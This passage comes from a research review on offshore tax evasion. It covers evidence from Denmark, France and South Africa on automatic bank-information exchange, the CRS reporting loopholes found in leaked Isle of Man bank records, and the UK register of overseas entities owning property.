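The table covers only accounts held in people's own names. Households hold 46% of their reported offshore wealth through companies, and the evidence on this wealth is thinner. Transfers to Danes from haven accounts whose owner was in another haven, a typical sign of a shell company, rose by about 500% after 2012, which suggests a strong response. Officials audited 26 of 4,619 holding companies with foreign accounts, and Boas and colleagues estimate from these audits that the companies still hid between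 DKK 1.9 billion and DKK 5.2 billion. They could not measure money moved between companies.

Boas and colleagues estimate the gain in revenue at about DKK 358 million (about $57 million) a year, or less than 0.02% of Danish GDP, assuming no improvement among holding companies. Of this, DKK 294 million came from money that owners brought home. Revenue was at least 7.7 times the cost to Danish officials and banks. The system may matter more for redistribution by making wealth harder to hide, so that a government can raise taxes on capital and lose less of the revenue to evasion. Boas and colleagues suggest this but do not test it.

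### Disclosure programmes before the deadline

Only 192 people had used Denmark's amnesty. France ran a similar programme from 2013 until 2017, when the first foreign bank reports arrived. Participants paid up to six years of back taxes with interest, but faced lower penalties and escaped criminal prosecution. The government presented the programme as a last chance before automatic exchange began.

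About 45,000 households in France came forward and disclosed €32 billion in assets, according to *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital* (Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues, 2026). The state immediately collected about €7.8 billion, roughly a quarter of the assets. Around 90% of the money was in Switzerland. Adjusted for population, participation was more than ten times as high as in Denmark. An earlier French programme in 2009, when bank secrecy was still strong, brought in only €1.2 billion.

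Davoine and colleagues checked whether disclosers stayed honest by comparing their tax returns with the reports that foreign banks later sent. The number who declared a foreign account closely matched the number that banks reported in 2018–2021. Their declared interest and dividends were only slightly below the banks' figures. Earlier researchers could not make this comparison because they saw only what participants chose to disclose.

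The wider French data show a similar change. French residents have had to declare foreign bank accounts since 1990, but fewer than 150,000 taxpayers did so in 2012, compared with almost 400,000 in 2018. Davoine and colleagues also compared taxpayers who had declared a foreign account before 2013 with those who had not. The two groups reported similar amounts of foreign financial income in 2011 and 2012, but by 2017 those with no declared account before 2013 reported about €250 million more.

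Part of this rise is expected, because people who declare nothing in one year can only declare more in later years. Davoine and colleagues therefore repeated the test, choosing the groups by their declarations up to 2010, and the gap still did not open until 2013. Excluding participants in the disclosure programme reduces the 2017 gap from €250 million to €180 million, so the programme directly explains more than a quarter of it. In 2014, the programme's peak year, participants declared more than half of all foreign financial income.

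Tax evaders faced other threats besides automatic exchange at the time. French courts had begun to convict people named in client data leaked from the bank HSBC, and foreign banks that feared prosecution were changing their practices. The French results cannot separate the effects of these pressures from those of the new rules. The Danish transfers may reflect them too, since a Swiss bank that pushed out undeclared customers in 2014 would have produced the same increase.

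In France, ownership of accounts abroad is heavily concentrated among people with the highest incomes. In 2021, about 48% of households in the top 0.01% by income appeared in the foreign banks' reports, compared with about 5% in the bottom half. Average foreign balances were almost €4 million in the top group and about €1,000 in the bottom half. Companies held 0.5% of the accounts but 36% of the reported wealth, and the top 0.01% owned about a quarter of the wealth held through companies.

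France also shows that a government can make good information less useful by changing its tax law. Participants in the programme added about €600,000 each to their declared taxable wealth, or about €20 billion in total, and paid about €6,000 more in wealth tax on average. In 2018, the year Switzerland and Singapore sent their first reports, France replaced its wealth tax with one on real estate alone. Officials could then see far more financial wealth abroad, but the wealth tax no longer applied to it, although France still taxed the income from the accounts.

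Disclosures in Switzerland also rose as automatic exchange approached, according to Davoine and colleagues. Baselgia's *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026) found that evasion was widespread among Swiss residents and less concentrated among the rich than in other European countries. Baselgia links this to the lack of third-party reporting in Switzerland before automatic exchange. When banks don't report to the tax authorities, people of more modest means can also evade tax easily.

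Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha (2021) used a disclosure programme and the threat of detection after the Panama Papers leak to study wealth tax evasion in Colombia. They estimate that two-fifths of the richest 0.01% evaded the tax, and that these evaders hid a third of their wealth offshore. Stronger enforcement raised revenue and the share paid by the rich. A newer Colombian study by Bachas and colleagues (2026) uses the banks' reports themselves. According to Boas and colleagues, its results, like those from France and South Africa, point to large improvements in compliance.

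These programmes let evaders off more lightly than the law would otherwise allow, and people who expect another amnesty have a reason to wait for it. The French programme partly avoided this problem because its deadline coincided with a real increase in the risk of detection.

### South Africa: more declared, little checked

South Africa is a useful test because its officials have fewer resources than Denmark's. Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel (2026), in *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?*, linked reports on more than one million foreign accounts to tax returns and audit records. By 2021, South Africans held $80–85 billion in these accounts, which was about 20% of GDP and about twice what earlier researchers estimated from international investment statistics. About three-quarters of the money was in tax havens.

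Declared foreign financial income was about $200 million a year from 2012 to 2015. It doubled to about $400 million by 2017, as the first reports arrived, and stayed there until 2020. The response came from people with large accounts. The number of taxpayers who declared more than $100,000 of foreign income almost tripled, while the number who declared less than $10,000 showed no clear break.

But foreign banks reported about $800 million a year, so South Africans declared only about half of their foreign income. The gap came mainly from people who had declared no foreign income before the reports began. The poorest account holders left almost 80% of their foreign income undeclared and the richest about 40%. Because the rich had far more foreign income, the top 1% still accounted for more than half of the undeclared total.

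Johannesen and colleagues then asked what happened to people who failed to declare. They compared taxpayers who had declared their foreign income with taxpayers who had not, but who were similar in age, income and employment and had similar amounts of foreign income in the same country. Officials corrected about 10% of such tax returns anyway, and failing to declare foreign income raised that risk by only about one percentage point. The increase approached five points for the largest amounts and was close to zero for amounts below the median.

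The small increase combines two opposite effects. Officials were about five percentage points less likely to check people who did not declare foreign income, but about five points more likely to correct their returns after checking them. In round numbers, officials checked 50% of the people who declared and corrected 25% of the returns they checked, for an overall correction rate of 12.5%. They checked 45% of those who did not declare and corrected 30% of the returns they checked, for an overall rate of 13.5%.

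Johannesen and colleagues think that officials chose whom to check partly based on their tax returns. A return with foreign income looks complicated and attracts attention, whereas an evader's return looks simple. If officials had instead compared each return with the bank's report, almost every evader would have faced a check.

Even a five-point increase is far below the 50% or more needed to make evasion unprofitable on average in the simple deterrence calculation. People with large accounts must therefore have feared more than the risk officials actually imposed. They may have expected checks to increase, feared prosecution, or assumed that officials would use the data they were known to hold. This response might weaken once people learn how rarely officials follow up, but declared income had not fallen by 2020.

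In *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?* (2026), a summary for policymakers, Johannesen and colleagues conclude that automatic exchange can be worthwhile even when officials concentrate on the largest accounts and do not pursue many smaller evaders. This is a sensible way for a government with few auditors to start, since the richest taxpayers have most of the undeclared income.

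### How strictly havens apply the rules

The quality of the reports depends on the banks' compliance, which in turn depends on officials in the haven. Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2023) tested compliance in *Lost in Information*, using records of transfers from 41 havens to Norwegian companies between 2014 and 2018. They looked at accounts in one haven whose direct owner was in another, such as a Swiss account belonging to a Panamanian company. Evaders have often used this arrangement, and the new rules require the bank to identify the ultimate owner. The study compared these accounts with ones whose direct owner was in the same haven as the bank.

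After the rules took effect in a haven, the value of transfers to Norway from the cross-haven accounts rose by about 63% relative to the comparison group. The increase was 73% where the haven's officials had actively instructed banks on the rules, for example through meetings and regular contact. Where they made little effort, Alstadsæter and colleagues found no statistically significant response. The quality of the haven's written law made less difference.

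The contrast is somewhat uncertain because only 211 of the 2,211 quarterly observations of cross-haven transfers came from havens with little outreach. The published standard errors imply overlapping ranges of roughly 6% to 183% for the active havens and −9% to 33% for the others. Active havens also tend to be richer and to hold more foreign deposits, so Alstadsæter and colleagues repeated the analysis without the largest financial centres. The pattern remained.

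They also studied the countries that receive the data, using the same international deposit statistics as the earlier studies of havens. Deposits in havens fell by an average of 26% after the rules took effect. The fall was almost twice as large for residents of countries where most people file tax returns electronically as for those of countries that rely on paper. Electronic filing predicted the response better than the tax authority's overall resources did, but it was the strongest of many characteristics they compared, so chance may have played some part. Electronic filing may also reflect a broader ability to handle data.

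The transfers to Norway rose years before Norwegian officials made much use of the reports, so the owners were probably responding to what they expected officials to do.

### Why the results differ

The Danish figure of 70% and the South African figure of one-half measure different things. The Danish figure is the fall in hidden wealth, including money that owners had already brought home. Johannesen and colleagues had no records of such transfers, so their South African figure covers only the income on accounts that remained abroad.

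In Denmark, about 28% of the income that foreign banks reported at first appeared to be missing from tax returns. Audits then suggested that bank errors and honest mistakes explained part of this gap, which left evasion at 16%. South Africa had no comparable audits. If errors were as common there, the real rate of evasion on reported income would be nearer 30% than 50%. But the total amount of evasion could be higher, because South African officials could match only about 60% of reported balances to a taxpayer in 2019, and some accounts never appear in a report.

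Even after this adjustment, South Africans evaded more. The three governments received reports in the same format, often from the same banks, so the most likely reason is how officials used the data. Denmark wrote to account holders and could audit people whose returns did not match their banks' reports. From 2019, France used the reports to pre-tick the foreign-account box on tax returns. South African officials appear to have made few systematic comparisons of returns with bank reports.

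Audits are expensive, however, and how much they bring in depends on whom officials choose. The Danish audits brought in about DKK 133,000 (about $21,000) per person for the 100 largest gaps but only about DKK 3,000 (about $500) for the smallest. Officials would therefore lose money by auditing every mismatch, and letters or pre-filled tax returns suit small accounts better. Better bank reports would also help, because officials need reliable figures to automate corrections.

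In Denmark, new declarations came mainly from people with small accounts, whereas in South Africa they came from people with large ones. Johannesen and colleagues suggest that wealthy Danes had already closed their hidden accounts, so fewer remained to be declared. Danish officials may also have pursued small accounts more strictly.

### How far the results extend

Boas and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other countries with well-funded tax authorities. Almost every major offshore bank has at least one Danish customer and sends the same kind of report to other governments, so missing reports are probably a problem elsewhere too. The Danish authority also does not use the data especially aggressively. But it already had excellent records of domestic wealth and of transfers abroad, which many governments lack. In an earlier summary, *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information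 Exchange* (2024), Boas and colleagues warned that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports might benefit less.

The benefit can still be substantial, as it was in South Africa, but South Africa is a middle-income country with detailed tax records. No low-income country had joined the CRS by 2022, while more than 80% of high-income countries had, so nobody has been able to measure its effect in a low-income country. Governments that share their records with researchers may also be better than average at using them, which would make the benefit in other countries smaller than in the published results.

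The data also end early, in 2018 for the Norwegian transfers, 2019 for the Danish reports, and 2021 for the South African and French reports. Since then, evaders have had years to find gaps in the rules, and officials have had years to improve their matching and follow-up. The studies cannot show which side has gained more.

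## Leaked bank records and the use of shell companies

The tax records from Denmark, France and South Africa show how people responded when foreign banks reported their accounts. They show much less about accounts that banks did not have to report, many of which belong to companies. An investor can hold an account through a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and holds assets for someone else. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) requires banks to identify the people who control some companies but not others. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) uses records that a hacker took from one bank to measure how much wealth there goes unreported as a result.

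### How the rules treat a company's account

Banks classify most companies as passive or active. A passive company gets at least half of its income from sources such as interest, dividends and rent, or holds at least half of its assets to produce such income. An active company, such as a consultancy or a factory, is below half on both measures. Companies listed on a stock exchange also count as active.

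For a passive entity, the bank must identify the beneficial owners. It reports the company's details and those of each owner who lives in a participating country. For an active entity, it reports only the company, and only to the country where the company is resident. Suppose a British resident owns a consultancy in Luxembourg that has an account on the Isle of Man. Luxembourg learns about the account but not the owner, and it has no duty to tell the United Kingdom. If the consultancy is also on the Isle of Man, the bank sends no report.

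The company declares its own class when it opens the account, and bank staff check the declaration against what they know about the company's business. According to the OECD's commentary on the rules, the bank can skip the declaration if its own files or public information reasonably show that the company is active. Parrinello points out that a bank may be tempted to accept a doubtful claim that a company is active, because doing so saves work and keeps the client.

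Two thresholds let more owners go unreported. A bank can ignore a company account that existed before the rules took effect until its balance exceeds $250,000 at the end of a year. Because only the year-end balance counts, an owner can stay below the limit by moving money out in December. Banks also generally look for owners with more than 25% of a company. If four siblings own 25% each, the bank may find no owner to report and name a senior manager instead.

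The widest gap concerns investment entities. The CRS requires trust companies, fund managers and investment advisers to report, and a bank does not have to report an account that belongs to another financial institution. A company that earns its income from a portfolio of shares can become an investment entity if one of these firms manages it. The manager, rather than the bank, then has to report the owner, so an owner who controls the manager is in effect reporting on himself.

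The rules partly guard against this. Tax Notes' *Clearer CRS Guidance Needed for U.S. Benefit Plans* (2017) explains that a professionally managed investment entity in a country outside the CRS counts as passive, so the bank must ask who controls it. To avoid that question, an owner needs a company in a participating country, and many tax havens participate.

### Where the report stops for one investor

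Suppose a British resident holds shares worth $5 million at a bank on the Isle of Man and receives $200,000 a year in dividends.

| How he holds the shares | What the bank must report | What the British authority learns from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| In his own name | Him and his account | His name, the $5 million and the $200,000 |
| Through a passive company | The company and him as its owner | The same, plus the company's name |
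| Through an active company on the Isle of Man | Nothing | Nothing |
| Through a company that a local trust company manages | Nothing | Nothing, because the trust company has to report him |

A company that only holds his shares is passive because all its income is dividends. He could change its class by lying or by adding a real business. If the company also buys a hotel worth $6 million with income of $1 million a year, the shares make up 45% of its assets and the dividends 17% of its income. The company is now active, and the bank can leave him out without breaking any rule.

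The trust company is simpler, because he doesn't need a hotel. If it reports as it should, the British authority receives the same information as if he held the shares in his own name. If he controls the trust company and it doesn't report, the authority can't trace the shares beyond it, even though the bank has complied fully.

The American system, FATCA, has the same gap, which lawyers call the "shell bank" loophole. According to PwC's *Loophole preventing the FATCA reporting of a U.S. person*, the late billionaire Robert Brockman hid about $2.7 billion from the US tax authority by using offshore entities that qualified as financial institutions, which meant his Swiss banks did not report him. Noked and Marcone (2023), in *Closing the "Shell Bank" Loophole*, call it the largest individual tax evasion case in American history. They reject the US Senate Finance Committee's view that weak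 enforcement is the root cause, and they want the CRS changed along with FATCA.

Even a complete report may not lead to any tax, because the dividends belong to the company, and in some countries the owner owes income tax on them only when the company pays them out.

### What the Isle of Man records show

In November 2019, a transparency collective published leaked records from the Isle of Man branch of Cayman National Bank. The records cover more than 37,000 accounts and about 4,500 customers between 2007 and 2019, and include the reports staff prepared for foreign tax authorities. Bomare and Collin could therefore compare what customers held with what the bank apparently reported. They left out trusts, which were 57% of customers, because unrelated changes in British tax law affected them during the same years.

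In 2018, the bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there, because investment entities had to report it instead.

| Wealth of residents of participating countries, 2018 | Share of the total | Share of the part the bank was responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Investment entities had to report it | 81% | – |
| The bank reported it | about 9% | 50% |
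| The rules exempted it | about 6% | 32% |
| It seemed reportable, but the bank apparently did not report it | about 4% | 18% |

The share of the wealth that tax authorities learned of depends almost entirely on whether the investment entities complied, and their reports were not in the leak. The authorities learned of roughly 90% of the wealth if all the entities complied and 9% if none did.

In 2016 the bank reported 89% of the value of accounts that people held in their own names, and in 2018 it reported 98%. For companies other than investment entities, it reported only 35% of the value in 2018. Another 27% belonged to active companies in places to which the island sends no data, mostly the island itself, and 10% was in older accounts below $250,000.

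Bomare and Collin could not explain why the bank left out the accounts that seemed reportable. For example, it did not appear to report passive companies with Indian owners, although India receives data from the island. The bank may have made mistakes or read the rules differently, or it may have had information that was missing from the leak.

Some owners could also have avoided reporting by putting their accounts in the names of local residents, whose accounts the bank does not report abroad. Bomare and Collin looked for a rise in new accounts with local owners after the island announced an exchange agreement with the United Kingdom in 2012. They found none, which suggests that this practice was not common.

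### How far one small bank can be trusted as evidence

The reported totals imply that the split into 50%, 32% and 18% covers only about $34 million, so a few large clients could change it. The share of company wealth that escaped through the active class was 15% in 2016, 48% in 2017 and 27% in 2018. The Tax Justice Network, which also analysed leaked data from a small private bank on the island, warns that such data do not represent the whole world and may contain errors.

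Bomare and Collin identified the owners of about 85% of the companies but could classify only 62% of them. A customer who gave the bank a false address or a front man's name looks honest in its files, so the true share of unreported wealth could be higher. The data also end in the early years of the CRS, and banks may have become better at applying it since then.

The dependence on investment entities is probably not unique to this bank. In 2021 the Isle of Man had 11 banks but more than 9,000 financial institutions reporting under the CRS. Tax havens also have more such institutions per resident than countries with similar incomes. The 81% may be unusual, but other havens also leave much of the reporting to firms that are smaller than banks and less supervised.

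### Accounts that closed before the first report

The records also show what customers did as the rules approached. Bomare and Collin compared customers from countries that were joining an exchange agreement with customers from countries that had not yet joined or never did. One quarter after an announcement, companies with reportable owners were about 10% more likely to have closed their accounts. Individuals hardly reacted to the announcements, but they were about 3% more likely to close an account in the three months before the reporting period began.

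Company owners may have moved earlier because they had professional advisers, or because a company takes longer to reorganise. The response was strongest for the British agreement and weaker for the CRS, while American-owned companies became more likely to keep their accounts after FATCA was announced.

Closures alone do not show that money left the system, because new customers may have replaced the old ones. The number of individual customers from reportable countries fell relative to other countries for about three years after the announcements, but the number of company owners did not. Bomare and Collin take this as a sign that companies still offered a way to stay unreported. But owners who had begun to declare their accounts would also have had no reason to leave, and the leak contains no tax returns that could show whether they had.

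An account that closes before the reporting period starts never appears in a report. If it closes during the period, the bank must report the closure but not the balance, according to the OECD's commentary. The long delay between announcement and first report therefore gave owners time to close their accounts. Bomare and Collin suggest that future laws should make banks report accounts that customers close in anticipation of reporting.

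### Companies in the official statistics

Government statistics cover far more accounts than the leak, although they include only what institutions reported. In the 16 countries that Boas and colleagues studied in 2025, companies and other entities held 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the reported wealth. Passive entities held about 25% of the reported wealth. Much of the remaining entity wealth belonged to active companies, many of which may be ordinary businesses with a foreign bank account.

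Passive entities are more common in financial centres. They held 63% of the wealth that financial centres reported to Denmark, compared with 17% of the wealth reported from elsewhere. The gap was smaller for Germany (23% compared with 10%) and the United Kingdom (24% compared with 20%).

In the French records that Davoine and colleagues used, the average account held through a company contained €2.9 million in 2021, compared with about €27,000 for an account in a person's own name. Almost 10% of households in the top 0.01% by income had an account through a company, compared with less than 1% of households outside the top 0.5%. If a small group came to own much of the world's AI capital, its members would probably hold more of their wealth through companies than the average foreign account holder does today.

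Tax authorities also find these accounts harder to use. The overall match rates of 82–96% mostly reflect accounts in people's own names, because individuals hold 97% of accounts. For accounts held by entities, the match rate was 72% in Belgium and 39% in Germany. Companies have no international identification number, and foreign banks often don't know a company's identification number in its home country.

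A report that identifies a company may not name the person behind it. The CRS requires institutions to look for the beneficial owners of passive-entity accounts, but only 60% of such accounts reported to Denmark and 59% of those reported to the United Kingdom came with information on the owner. An ownership register could supply some of the missing names if its entries were truthful.

The leaked records and the statistics both indicate that the system works much better for accounts in a person's own name. Denmark's estimated 70% fall in the offshore tax gap covers only these accounts.

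### Should banks report every account?

Bomare and Collin, like Parrinello, propose that banks should report all the accounts they hold, including those that investment entities now have to report. Noked (2019), in *FATCA, CRS, and the Wrong Choice of Who to Regulate*, sets out criteria for choosing who should carry a legal duty, which can help test this proposal. They are the cost of compliance, the distortions that the choice creates, and how likely each group is to break the rules.

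Relying on banks to identify company owners seems cheaper, because anti-money-laundering rules already require them to do so and officials would have far fewer institutions to supervise. On the Isle of Man, 11 banks would take over much of the work of thousands of smaller firms.

But the leaked records suggest that the banks' information is less complete than this argument assumes. Details of the beneficial owner were readily available for only about 60% of the companies, and the researchers had to search due diligence papers and outside sources to reach 85%. Some of the gaps concern companies that left the bank before the CRS began, but the bank would still have needed to do more work on its files. A bank may also know very little about the investors in a fund that pools money from hundreds of people. The fund's manager will usually have better information.

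Banks are probably more likely to comply than investment entities, since they face closer supervision and have a reputation to protect. But they also depend on their clients, and between 2016 and 2018 this bank reported only 60–77% of the value of the company accounts that Bomare and Collin considered reportable. If it had taken over reporting on the investment entities' accounts and reported the same share, tax authorities would have learned about roughly 60–70% of the wealth at the bank. That is far more than 9%, but less than the 90% they would have learned about if the investment entities had fully complied. The reform would have helped only if those entities were reporting less than the bank would have, and nobody has measured what they report.

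Owners could also respond to the proposal by moving their portfolios to banks in the United States, or into assets that banks do not hold. The proposal would not affect companies classed as active unless governments changed the rule for them too. Bomare and Collin would extend reporting to the owners of active companies, but exempt companies that can show real business activity. A French tax official, for example, has little interest in a French resident's pizza restaurant in Britain but more in a consultancy in Cyprus. At the leaked bank, removing all the exemptions for companies would have added at most about 6 percentage points to coverage, so investment entities are the larger problem.

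The recent amendments to the CRS do not go this far. The OECD's *Consolidated text of the Common Reporting Standard* (2025) describes stronger due diligence and reporting requirements. For instance, banks must now report what role an owner has in a company and whether the bank has a valid self-certification from that person. The Isle of Man has applied the new rules since January 2026, and the first reports are due in June 2027 (KPMG, 2026). The rules still separate active from passive entities, and Noked (2025) lists loopholes in the CRS and FATCA among the problems governments need to fix.

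Bomare and Collin also propose a less burdensome option, in which each bank would give its own tax authority a list of the customers it treats as investment entities, with their balances. Officials could then see which of these entities had failed to report. If an entity is in another country, the bank's tax authority would have to pass the information on. The lists would not expose entities that file false reports, but they would show how many file nothing. Governments need to know that number before they decide whether to move the whole reporting duty to banks.

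## Ownership registers and property records

A shell company can hide who owns a bank account. Owners can also move their money from banks into property, which the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) does not cover. Officials need a land registry to find out who holds a house and, if the holder is a company, an ownership register to identify the people behind it. *The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) counts nearly 100 countries that had set up ownership registers by February 2025.

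### Money that moved into property

Suppose a French resident had £2 million of undeclared securities at a bank in Jersey in 2015. Before the bank's first report, he sells them and buys a London flat through a new company in the British Virgin Islands. The British land registry lists the company as the owner, and nobody tells the French tax authority. If he rents out the flat, the company needs a bank account for the rent, and that bank should try to identify the company's owner. If he keeps the flat for himself, there may be no account to report. Since 2018 France's wealth tax has applied only to real estate, so it covers the flat but would no longer cover the securities.

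Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025), in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, found that people with offshore wealth replaced financial assets with British property when automatic exchange began. According to Parrinello, they estimate that about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into UK real estate. This implies that about $500 billion left in total.

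Bomare and Le Guern Herry could see which foreign companies bought property in England and Wales, but not who owned the companies. An earlier version of their paper, *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth* (2022), worked around this by using the Panama Papers and other leaked files to find which havens people from different regions use. Some havens mainly served residents of countries that were joining the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), while others mainly served people it did not affect. Purchases by companies from the two groups of havens had followed similar paths for 14 years, then diverged sharply after 2014. The leaks also identified the owners behind almost 4% of the purchases. Among these, owners from CRS countries increased their buying more than the others did.

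The amount is less certain than the shift itself. The land registry gives a price for only 36% of the purchases, so Bomare and Le Guern Herry had to predict the rest from each property's type, location and date. In their 2022 version, they estimated the sum at £16–19 billion (roughly $24–29 billion at the exchange rates of the time). They also estimated that 24–27% of the money that left havens went into property worldwide. That figure is not directly comparable with the later 9% because it includes other countries' markets.

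Many of the buyers lived in Britain and used foreign companies to buy homes there, either to hide their identity or to reduce certain property taxes. Britain's disclosure programmes saw no surge in 2014, unlike Norway's, which suggests that some British evaders bought property instead of coming forward. However, Norway offered more generous terms, with no penalties.

Selling securities to buy a house makes more sense for someone with old hidden savings than for the founder of an AI company, who would have to give up shares in the company. For AI capital, the shift from securities to housing matters mostly as a warning that some owners will move their wealth into whatever assets the rules leave out.

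### The planned exchange of property data

The OECD (2025) reports that 26 jurisdictions pledged in December 2025 to join a new agreement to share data on property holdings, sales and related income. The sharing will not start soon. The group includes the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Brazil, Korea and South Africa but not the United States, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland to sign up to OECD property initiative* (2025).

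In a policy brief, Parrinello expects the agreement to take effect in 2027, with the first exchanges in 2028. But in their joint statement, included in Irish Revenue's *Collective engagement to exchange readily available information on immovable property*, the governments aim to join "by 2029 or 2030", subject to domestic procedures. The UK government's *Joint statement for the automatic exchange of information on immovable property* (2025) gives the same years.

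The property agreement also requires less of participants than the CRS does, because no bank or other third party has to identify the owner. Once a year, tax authorities will send each other whatever information they can readily obtain, "as is", according to the OECD's *International tax compliance policies and best practices*. If British records contain only the name of the company in the British Virgin Islands, France will receive only that name.

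The exchange also would not help with British residents who own British homes through foreign companies, because no foreign authority has any information to send. In both cases, officials need to know who ultimately owns the company.

### What happened when Britain demanded names

In 2016, the British government promised a register of foreign companies that own British property, then let the plan lapse. It revived the plan after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Parliament passed the law in March. Companies House, the British registrar of companies, opened the Register of Overseas Entities on 1 August 2022. Since then, a foreign company has had to register before it can obtain legal title to British property. Existing owners had until 31 January 2023 to register. Companies that sold property after 28 February 2022 also had to register, so owners could not avoid the requirement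 by selling before the deadline. Penalties range from daily fines to five years in prison.

Collin and colleagues measured how a registration requirement for foreign companies affected their property purchases in England and Wales from 2020 to 2023. They compared companies from 53 tax havens with those from other foreign countries. Both groups had to register, but the haven companies had more secrecy to lose.

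The two groups' purchases moved in parallel until early 2022, when purchases by haven companies fell. The average haven's companies bought 3.6 fewer properties a month and spent £4.8 million less. Across the 53 havens, this comes to about £255 million a month, roughly a fifth of the £1.2 billion that all foreign companies had been spending. Most of the drop in spending came from companies in Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands. Without these five havens, the estimated fall is only about £25 million a month.

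The war is the obvious alternative explanation for the fall in purchases, because sanctions and the weaker rouble would have kept Russian buyers away in any case. Purchases did fall fastest through the havens that Russians used most. But on most measures, Collin and colleagues had to exclude at least ten of these havens before the overall fall stopped being statistically significant. Purchases also fell through havens popular with residents of CRS countries, who had originally moved money into property.

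Existing owners mostly kept their properties. The number of properties held by companies in tax havens fell by about 5% relative to other foreign companies, but this estimate is only weakly significant. Sales did not rise, and house prices showed no effect in areas with many offshore owners. Offshore companies own too few homes to move average prices much. Johannesen, Miethe and Weishaar's *Homes Incorporated* (2022) puts their share at 1.25% of the residential market, though about 15% at the top end of the market. Collin and colleagues also looked for buyers who had switched to British shell companies and found little sign of them.

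By contrast, an earlier study by Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi found no evidence that an American pilot programme reduced companies' purchases of expensive homes without a mortgage. From 2016 the US Treasury required these companies to report their beneficial owners, first in Manhattan and Miami and eventually in 21 counties.

They think the main reason is that the British register is public, whereas the US Treasury kept its data confidential and rarely shared them even with other agencies. A buyer in London had to worry about journalists as well as officials. This is plausible, but they could not test it, and the programmes also differed in other ways. The British law was permanent, covered the whole country and existing owners, and made registration a condition of legal title, while the American pilot covered only certain purchases in certain counties.

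### How many owners the register reveals

Cowdock, a researcher at Transparency International UK, examined the register the day after the deadline for existing owners and found that about 14,500 of the 32,440 companies required to register were missing. More than 3,000 others had named another anonymous company as their owner, and almost 52,000 properties still had no identifiable owner.

In January 2026, the British research group Tax Policy Associates repeated the exercise in *Who secretly owns Britain*. It matched nearly 100,000 properties in England and Wales to the register and found that the real owner was hidden for 44% of them. The table compares that share for older and recent purchases.

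| What the register shows about the owner | Properties bought before 2023 | Properties bought in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The company has not registered | 9% | 1% |
| The company declares that it has no beneficial owner | 9% | 19% |
| The company names another foreign company | 5% | 4% |
| The company names only a trustee | 22% | 12% |
| The company names the real owner | 55% | 64% |

Almost every buyer now registers, since a company cannot obtain legal title otherwise, but this rule gives buyers much less reason to file truthfully. The share of companies that declare no beneficial owner has doubled. Some of these declarations are true, because a fund with many small investors may have no owner above the threshold, but Tax Policy Associates suspects that weak enforcement has made people more willing to file false ones.

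The 44% figure overstates how much is hidden from HMRC, the British tax authority. The public register shows only the trustee, but companies must give Companies House details of the people behind a trust, and Companies House passes these to HMRC. If the details are accurate, HMRC lacks the owner's name for about 23% of the properties rather than 44%. The public has been able to apply for trust information only since 2025.

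Estimates of the value of offshore-owned property vary widely. Tax Policy Associates puts the total at roughly £460 billion and the part with hidden owners at £190 billion, although its own breakdown by category adds up to about £163 billion. It extrapolates from the prices of recent sales and describes the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Collin and colleagues valued each property at the average local house price and estimated that companies in tax havens own £45–78 billion worth, which they consider an underestimate.

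### How owners keep their names out

Owners can stay hidden in several ways, some of them legal. The simplest is to hold a stake below the register's reporting threshold. In Britain that threshold is 25%, the same one that banks generally use, so a company that five relatives own equally can truthfully declare that it has no beneficial owner if none of them controls it in another way.

A nominee is a person who agrees to appear as the owner on someone else's behalf, often an employee of a firm that manages companies for clients. Collin and colleagues estimated how common this is. Among companies from tax havens, 73% named a person as their owner, compared with 66% of companies from other countries. When the researchers excluded people who gave an address in a tax haven and people who appeared only behind a trust or nominee firm, the share fell to 42% for haven companies but only to 65% for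 the others.

The 42% is probably too low, because some people with an address in Jersey or Monaco really live there and own the property. The gap between the two groups is still large. Havens whose companies named fewer credible owners also tended to see smaller falls in the property those companies held, which fits the idea that owners with a good nominee had no reason to sell.

Other companies break the rules outright by not filing, or by naming a foreign company that is not on the register. Officials can detect both automatically, because either the entry is missing or the chain of ownership stops at the foreign company.

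False names are harder to catch. Before a foreign company registers, a regulated professional must verify the identity of the owner it names. This check confirms that the person exists but not that they own the company. The older register of British companies lacked even this check, and people set up companies under names such as Donald Duck. In 2024, Companies House gained stronger powers to challenge suspicious filings.

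HMRC could check some register entries against foreign banks' reports. If a bank in Jersey reports that a British resident controls a company in the British Virgin Islands, and the register lists somebody else as its owner, at least one of the two records is wrong. This would work only where the bank has to name the company's owner.

### Privacy and public access in Europe

Privacy law can limit public access to ownership registers. A 2018 EU directive opened company ownership registers to everyone, but the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that rule in November 2022, in cases against Luxembourg's register. One owner had argued that publication exposed him to risks such as kidnapping. The judges held that general access seriously interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection, because anyone could look up a person's investments and copy the data for other uses.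 They accepted that fighting money laundering was a good reason to collect owners' names, but not that it made publishing them strictly necessary.

Supporters of open registers reply that outsiders find problems that officials miss. Cowdock and Tax Policy Associates could count the hidden owners in Britain only because anyone can read the register, and Collin and colleagues point to dozens of press investigations that used it. Collin and colleagues also note that the court cited a lack of evidence of public benefit. Their own results provide some, but they show a fall in purchases rather than crimes detected or tax collected.

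The privacy argument is strongest for owners who have done nothing wrong and face a real threat. It is not a reason to deny access to the tax authority, which already holds far more sensitive data about the same people. Officials kept their access after the ruling, so for tax purposes the main loss is scrutiny by journalists and campaigners, who had been checking the entries for free.

In 2024 the EU replaced the old rule with a directive that lets people with a legitimate interest consult the registers. Journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering are presumed to have such an interest. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to apply these access rules. By July 2029 they must also give officials a single access point for property records. The exchange of property data is due to begin at about the same time.

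### The American register

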